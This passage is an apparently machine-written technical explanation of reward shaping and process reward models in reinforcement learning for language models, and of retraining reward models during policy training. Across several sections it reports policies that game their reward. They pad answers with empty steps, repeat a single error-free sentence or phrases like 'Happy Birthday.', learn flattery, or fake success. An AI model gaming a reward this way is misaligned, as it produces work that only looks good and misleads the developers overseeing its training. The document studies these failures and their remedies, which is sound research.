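This total depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. In the example, setting the final potential to zero adds a last difference of −0.7, which brings the total to −0.4 for both the short and the padded response.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other addition to the reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the converse still holds with some kinds of extra knowledge. In a well-known failure from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

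For text, the condition that the potential ends at zero is crucial. A prefix contains everything written so far, so the running total of any set of step rewards can serve as a potential whose differences equal those rewards. This is true even of the exploitable sum, which has a running total of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8. That sum changes the objective because its running total doesn't return to zero at the end.

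From token $t$ onwards, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the return becomes $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, as if Φ were a baseline. Wiewiora similarly found, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for algorithms that learn Q-values, adding differences of a potential to the rewards produces the same updates as using that potential for the initial Q-values. A good potential can therefore speed up learning, but it can't change the policy's goal.

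### Padding in practice

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, and the policy learned to pad its output. They had added the process reward model's scores to a reward for correct answers. To label a step, they had a 7-billion-parameter model continue from it eight times and marked the step correct if any continuation succeeded.

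The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with sensible steps that scored 0.93 to 0.98, then added steps consisting of an emoji or a word such as "nothing". The process reward model gave these only 0.12 to 0.20, but the response still earned a total of 146.42 because each positive score, however low, raised the total. In the paper's main settings, a correct answer earned 5, so 34 empty steps at 0.15 each would earn slightly more.

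They tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score $q_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\ 0) .$$

Good steps and high-scoring padding then receive zero reward, and poor steps receive a negative reward. The other remedy, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

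Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. The process rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to that step's score, $q_k$, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score. From the start of the response, the total reward is the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, so padding can't inflate it. But at any later point, the policy can gain 0.7 by writing an empty step valued at 0.7 instead of the last step. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive because no step then scores above zero.

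The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the policy always picks its most likely token.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Plus process scores | 11.16 (after one epoch) |
| Plus normalised process scores | 29.66 (after two epochs), 12.36 (after five) |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus clipping and Delta | 31.44 |

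Clipping and Delta prevented the collapse, but the process reward model then added little. Across six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding its scores with both remedies applied changed this accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were somewhat larger, up to 1.8 points, when the policy sampled its answers at random.

### The minimum over steps

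Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing of rewards for most hacking of process reward models. Their method, PURE, values a response by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and later steps get zero. To implement this, they multiply each step's score by a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-q_j/T}} ,$$

which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score when $T$ is small. At the setting they used, $T = 0.1$, padding can still pay slightly. In the running example, it raises the weighted total from 0.54 to 0.58, although the true minimum stays at 0.5.

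In one experiment, a process reward model trained on PRM800K supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed at training step 25. The policy's planning steps had received high scores and its incorrect solution steps low ones, so it learned to plan without solving anything. When the minimum step reward was used instead, the policy averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% when a verifier supplied the reward.

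However, the policy eventually hacked the reward in every run that relied only on the process reward model. In the main run this happened at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy wrote text such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

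Taking the minimum also contributes, because it gives a policy an incentive to say less. The next table applies different rules to the running example and to a response consisting of a single uninformative sentence, assuming the process reward model scores that sentence 0.7. It excludes any reward for a correct answer. The rule that sums logarithms comes from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which warns that process rewards can teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

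| Rule | Three real steps | With three empty steps added | One empty sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Sum of log scores | −1.56 | −2.63 | −0.36 |
| Clipped scores, η = 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Differences, keeping the final value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Differences, with a final potential of zero | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Clipping, taking logarithms and using the minimum all stop padding from raising the reward, but they score the empty sentence above the real attempt. A reward for correct answers can outweigh this. When Cheng and colleagues added the verifier's reward on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average score across five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the average scores of the three versions of PURE differed by at most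 0.7 points.

Doubling the weight of the process rewards made even the mixed reward fail, this time with Qwen2.5-7B. The policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the verifier still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a faster collapse with another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, using the minimum step score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence scored well because it contains no errors, and this process reward model checks only for errors.

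Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO and the main PURE runs used RLOO, neither of which has a critic. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which has a critic, and their policy also hacked the reward.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also reward changes in value, but they define value as the chance that a different policy, the prover, would finish the solution correctly. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. Changes in the policy's own success rate wouldn't add anything, because they are the advantages the policy gradient already uses, and adding them again only makes the update larger.

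The theorem seems to rule out any benefit from a prover too. Added up over a whole response, the prover's changes in value equal the final outcome minus a constant for the prompt, so full returns would merely count the outcome twice. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change. They update the policy in proportion to

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a) ,$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after step $a$, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α sets how much the prover counts. The theorem doesn't cover this update, so the prover can change what the policy learns.

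Suppose a policy succeeds 10% of the time after step A and 15% after step B, while A raises the prover's chance of success by 30 percentage points and B leaves it unchanged. With α = 1, A gets a reward of 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and B gets 0.15. The policy will learn to write A more often, although it currently succeeds more often after B. This helps if the policy later learns to complete solutions that include A; otherwise it is a mistake. In their analysis, a good prover distinguishes clearly between the policy's possible steps without disagreeing too strongly with the policy about which are better.

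A very strong prover fails the first requirement. Letting the policy make $K$ attempts and keeping a correct one, if there is any, can produce a stronger prover, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. If the policy succeeds at rates of 0.1 and 0.3 after two different steps, the gap between the success rates is 0.2 with one attempt and 0.42 with four. With 32 attempts it is only 0.03, because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step.

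The padding problem returned when the reward was a strong prover's chance of success rather than the change in that chance. The policy only rephrased the question. A strong prover is just as likely to solve the problem after a restatement, so the restatement earns a high score.

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's advantages and combined it with an outcome reward. They report that Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters reached more than 7% higher accuracy when trained this way than with the outcome reward alone, and about the same accuracy as that baseline with one-fifth to one-sixth of the data. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning.

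The policies in training soon surpassed that prover, but the frozen network kept helping. Unlike DVPO's value model, it doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, because it predicts the success of a fixed prover. The network may still be wrong about unfamiliar prefixes, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that its errors limit the method.

### Errors that differences leave in place

Rewarding the change in score at each step removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't correct errors in the final score. If developers keep the final value, as RFPO in effect does, the rewards add up to that value minus a constant, and a policy can raise the total by writing whatever the scorer overrates.

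In their other experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success at each step, and took its score at the last step as the entire reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. A policy this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance to earn the reward with correct solutions. Easier problems might have given a less extreme result.

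To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. Before this training, rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores given by a larger Skywork model, which suggests that testing on ordinary solutions can miss weaknesses that a policy will find.

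A potential that is zero at the final step avoids this problem, but the final reward still comes from a verifier or an ordinary reward model, whose errors remain.

The theorem also assumes full returns. With γ = 1, the one-step error in GAE becomes

$$r_t + \big(\hat V + \Phi\big)(s_{t+1}) - \big(\hat V + \Phi\big)(s_t) ,$$

as if the critic had predicted $\hat V + \Phi$ for the original reward. Errors in Φ therefore act like errors in the critic, and when λ is below 1 they bias the update until the critic learns to offset them.

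Finally, the potential has to stay fixed. *Calculus on MDPs* describes extensions to potentials that depend on the action or the time step. But if developers keep the final value and retrain the process reward model during the run, as methods like PRIME do, they change the reward itself.

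## Retraining the reward model during policy training

Retraining the reward model changes the goal of training, whereas refitting the critic does not. Developers may want this change if the old reward model rewarded the wrong responses. They can collect comparisons of the policy's new responses and use them to retrain the model. How much this helps depends largely on where the new labels come from.

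### Why new samples need outside labels

Suppose the reward model scores a flattering version of an answer 1 point above a plain version. It thereby predicts that people will choose the flattering version 73% of the time, but in fact only 30% do. The policy soon learns to flatter, so its new responses are full of the text that the reward model gets wrong. The responses alone don't show that the scores are too high. Let $g$ be the gap between the two scores and $p$ the share of new labels that favour flattery. The Bradley–Terry loss and its slope are

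$$L(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - p .$$

With human labels, $p$ is 0.30 and the slope is 0.73 − 0.30 = 0.43, so training lowers the gap until it reaches −0.85, where the prediction matches the human labels. If the labels are drawn at random from the reward model's own predictions, $p$ is 0.73 and the slope is zero, so the gap doesn't change on average. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, $p$ is 1 and the slope is −0.27, so training widens the gap and increases the error.

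The critic avoids this problem because its labels come from another network, the reward model. The reward model likewise needs labels from a source that doesn't share its errors.

### The predicted gain from several rounds

In their study of over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold score to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ equal rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh labels for each. One round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$ to the gold score, and all $k$ rounds add

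$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d \log k .$$

The last term is the gain over a single round. For four rounds, $\log k$ is 1.39. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold scores are:

| Total distance $d$ | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.97 |
| 7.4 | 1.48 | 3.53 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 5.56 |
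| 29.6 | −2.28 | 5.91 |

When each of the four rounds stops at its own peak, the overall peak moves from $d$ = 7.4 to $d$ = 29.6, and the best gold score is four times as high.

This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues infer the second assumption from how KL divergence grew in their runs. The formula also can't hold for very large $k$. At $d$ = 7.4, it gives a gold score of nearly 12 after a thousand rounds, but only because its slope is infinite at zero distance. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round, which they did not determine.

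Retraining doesn't recover the losses reflected in α, such as those from independent noise in the proxy. If the proxy score rises by 0.8 per unit of distance while α is 0.6, the difference is a loss of 0.2 per unit, or 4 points at $d$ = 20, regardless of the number of retraining rounds.

Under the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, going from 75,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the highest possible gain by only 9% when their σ is 1 and $p$ is 0.01. But their proof assumes that the choice of which responses to compare carries no information about the gold reward. In a second round, the policy has already learned from the first round's labels, so its responses do carry such information and the limit no longer applies. Four rounds of labelling could therefore raise the gain more than collecting the same number of comparisons at once.

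### Rounds of human labelling

Ziegler and colleagues tested retraining with human labellers in 2019. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy whose reward model was retrained during the run over the one whose reward model was frozen 71% of the time. The policy with the frozen reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. For continuing a text in a given style, the frozen reward model did about as well, possibly because such tasks need very little data.

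In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also repeatedly collected new preferences and retrained their reward model for a chat assistant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says Bai's team did this because the reward model was poorly calibrated for high-scoring responses, which were rare in its training data. Bai's team restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round.

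Human labels are expensive, which limits how often developers can use them to retrain the reward model. If people prefer the plain answer only 60% of the time, developers need about 100 comparisons to place that preference two standard errors from an even split, and a policy may develop many such habits at once. Mistakes that labellers share are a harder problem, because new labels repeat them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. New comparisons from the same viewpoint would have repeated the error, and further training would have made the illusion more convincing.

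### Four rounds with simulated labellers

Wolf and colleagues ran four full rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the score stayed positive at the same divergence under every method of combining the preference data. This held even when the reward model was trained on only the newest preferences, so recent data helped without any increase in quantity. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best, particularly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. The old preferences probably still mattered because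 a restarted policy produces familiar kinds of text again before it reaches new ones.

Some of the benefit of pooling may occur only with datasets this small. By the third round, pooling would bring the data past the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed, though their study used different models and prompts.

Reusing the old reward models was less effective than reusing the old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all reward models trained so far worked about as well as using only the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

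Most variants gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. Each new reward model's scores could be trusted over a wider range of text, but in every round the two distributions diverged again when the policy moved far enough from the text in the preference data.

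Restarting the policy mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and the mean gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from led to steady gains on average, but couldn't recover the runs that had over-optimised badly.

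In Gao and colleagues' prediction, every round continues from the last, and their calculation with many rounds has each one stop early. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough to go past the peak, so their results are stronger evidence that stopping late does harm than that the $\log k$ term is wrong. With restarts, the formula doesn't apply, because every round covers the whole distance again and the improvement comes from a better reward model.

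### Process rewards that follow a verifier

A verifier can label every new response at almost no cost, so developers can retrain the reward model as often as the critic. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PRIME, which gives each token a reward but needs a label only for the final answer.

PRIME's process reward model is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token depends on how much likelier the token is under this model than under the reference model:

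$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} .$$

With β = 0.05, a token that is twice as likely gets a reward of 0.035. Let $v_{\text{end}}$ be the sum of these rewards over the response. After each batch, PRIME adjusts $\phi$ so that $\sigma(v_{\text{end}})$ predicts whether the verifier accepted the answer. This training produces token-level rewards without labels for individual steps, a result PRIME takes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The policy's advantage combines these rewards with the verifier's reward.

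Cui and colleagues compared three process reward models for a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics and code. They trained the first in advance on 500,000 extra responses from other models, then froze it. The second started from the same weights but kept training on the policy's responses. The third started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, so it gave every token zero reward at first, and it also trained throughout.

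Cui and colleagues then tested how often each reward model scored a correct response above an incorrect one. The frozen model started out accurate but got steadily worse during the run, while both retrained models improved. The policy trained with the retrained version of the pretrained scorer did better than the one trained with the frozen version. The policy whose reward model started as a copy of itself did best, even though that copy had no prior training as a scorer. The researchers suspect that the 500,000 responses used to pretrain the scorer were too unlike the policy's own. The frozen model didn't cause a collapse, but it supplied only part of the reward, and the verifier supplied the rest.

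PRIME raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% over 240 steps, while RLOO with the verifier alone reached 36.9%. Each PRIME step took 28% longer.

### PRIME's scores as a baseline and as a reward

Cui and colleagues also used the same network in a critic's role. Let $v_t$ be the sum of process rewards before token $t$, and $r_o$ the verifier's reward. The two versions compute the advantage as

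$$\text{baseline: } A_t = r_o - v_t, \qquad \text{reward: } A_t = r_o + v_{\text{end}} - v_t .$$

The second did much better than the first, which, like an ordinary critic, gave no improvement over training without a baseline. They conclude that process reward models work better as rewards than as values.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the baseline, because PRIME trains $v_{\text{end}}$ as the log-odds of a correct answer rather than as an expected reward. A response with a 95% chance of being correct gets a $v_{\text{end}}$ of 2.9, although the verifier's reward is at most 1. If $v_t$ is already that high near the end, even a correct answer gets an advantage of about −1.9. This makes the policy gradient very noisy but doesn't bias it. Converting $v_t$ to a probability first would have made the comparison fairer. However, the ordinary critic, which has the right scale, didn't help either.

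The two formulas differ only by $v_{\text{end}}$, the learned score for the complete response. The version that works therefore exposes the policy to errors in that score, so it matters that PRIME keeps correcting the score with the verifier.

### Training a reward model to imitate a verifier

A verifier makes mistakes too. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts and checks mathematical answers. Of the answers it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. They therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the reference answer along with the response. On the same kind of test, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

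Cooper trains the policy with GRPO on the reward model's scores and updates the reward model at every step. Each update trains the reward model to give a higher score to a policy response that Math-Verify accepts than to a copy of that response that another language model has edited to reach a wrong answer.

Of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected in the test, 204 were correct, so using the policy's own rejected responses as the bad examples would be simpler but would mislabel more than a quarter of them. The edited copies avoid this problem, but they don't directly train the reward model on the wrong answers to which it currently gives high scores.

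The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model, frozen | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model, retrained (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but their five scores average 29.2. With that reward model, Qwen's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and its accuracy on one of the benchmarks began to collapse. The reward stayed around 0.5 with Cooper.

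Retraining barely changed the reward model's test accuracy, which stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The frozen model scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy still exploited it. Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor predictor of whether the policy will exploit a reward model, because the test set doesn't contain the responses the policy will learn to produce.

Cooper beats Math-Verify alone by only about half a point on each model. For problems with a usable verifier, the experiment shows that retraining can make a learned reward safe to optimise, but it gives developers little reason to choose a learned reward over the verifier.

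### Labels from the model itself

Some methods produce new labels without people or verifiers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes self-rewarding models, in which one language model both writes and evaluates the reasoning. This can work to the extent that the model judges better than it writes. A judge that reasons in text before deciding may also catch errors that a reward model misses in a single pass. But if the judge favours flattery as much as the reward model does, the new labels will too.

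*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tested a related method, RLP-SPG, which samples new responses from the policy, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model rated the trained policy's response higher than the dataset's response. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, OCRM, which uses only the old human-style labels.

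| Task and model | PPO, frozen reward model | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Retraining on synthetic labels with RLP-SPG did worse than no retraining in three of the four settings. This evidence is limited because the comparison had to use a reimplementation of RLP-SPG, and most settings were run only once. On summarization, RLP-SPG was also trained on fewer samples than PPO.

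The results also depend on the starting model. In Zhu and colleagues' test with majority-vote labels, GRPO made the weaker model worse but not the stronger one. A majority vote is informative only if the model's errors differ between attempts.

### Reweighting old comparisons

OCRM tries to keep the reward model current without new samples or labels. A small reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, so its best fit depends on which responses count most. The original comparisons come from the initial policy $\pi^1$. To fit the reward model to the current policy $\pi^i$, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by

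$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_c \mid x)\;\pi^i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_c \mid x)\;\pi^1(y_r \mid x)} ,$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred response and $y_r$ the other one. Comparisons of responses that the current policy would write then count more. With unlimited data, this gives the same reward model as new comparisons from the current policy would.

In practice the weights vary enormously. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token responses 10% more likely, their comparison gets a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, and a few such pairs would determine the fit. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest possible weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

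They control this by capping the ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. This can increase a comparison's weight by at most 0.23%, and even a comparison whose responses have become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps 90% of its weight. The weighting can therefore hardly make the refitted reward model differ from the original.

After each stage, OCRM also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one, and this change seems to account for most of the improvement. In a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%. The last gain, of 1.1 points, is too small to mean much, since changing the power from 0.001 to 0.003 in another test moved the win rate by four points, and changing it to 0.01 moved the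 win rate back.

Moving the reference is a way of loosening the penalty. If each stage reaches its best policy and the reward stays the same, two stages give

$$\pi^3 \propto \pi^2 e^{R/\beta} \propto \pi^1 e^{2R/\beta} ,$$

which is the best policy for a single stage with half the β. Yet lowering β in ordinary PPO did not match OCRM's gold score, so the gradual path may matter as well as the destination.

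Even with exact weights, reweighting can only make better use of the comparisons labellers have already made. If none of the old responses flatter the user, the reward model can't learn from them how people judge flattery, however they are weighted.

### A new reward model makes the critic stale

Changing the reward model also disrupts the critic, even if the policy stays the same. The true value of a prefix shifts by

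$$V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_{\text{new}}(s,y) - R_{\text{old}}(s,y)\big] .$$

If the new reward model scores flattering responses 0.5 lower, and the policy flatters in 60% of its responses from some prefix, the value of that prefix immediately drops by 0.3. The critic's prediction is then outdated, and when λ is below 1, it can steer the policy back towards the flattery that retraining was meant to discourage.

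Ackermann and colleagues reset the critic whenever they retrain the reward model. Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining every 100,000, and they think this is because the critic needs time to become accurate again. Developers who use PPO therefore have to balance the risk of an outdated reward model against the risk of an untrained critic.

Cooper and the main version of PRIME avoid this trade-off by taking the baseline from other responses to the same prompt, scored by the same version of the reward model. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME also improved PPO, which uses a critic, so a critic can still work with a changing reward. PRIME changes its process rewards slightly at every step, so the critic has to adjust less than it would to a new reward model.
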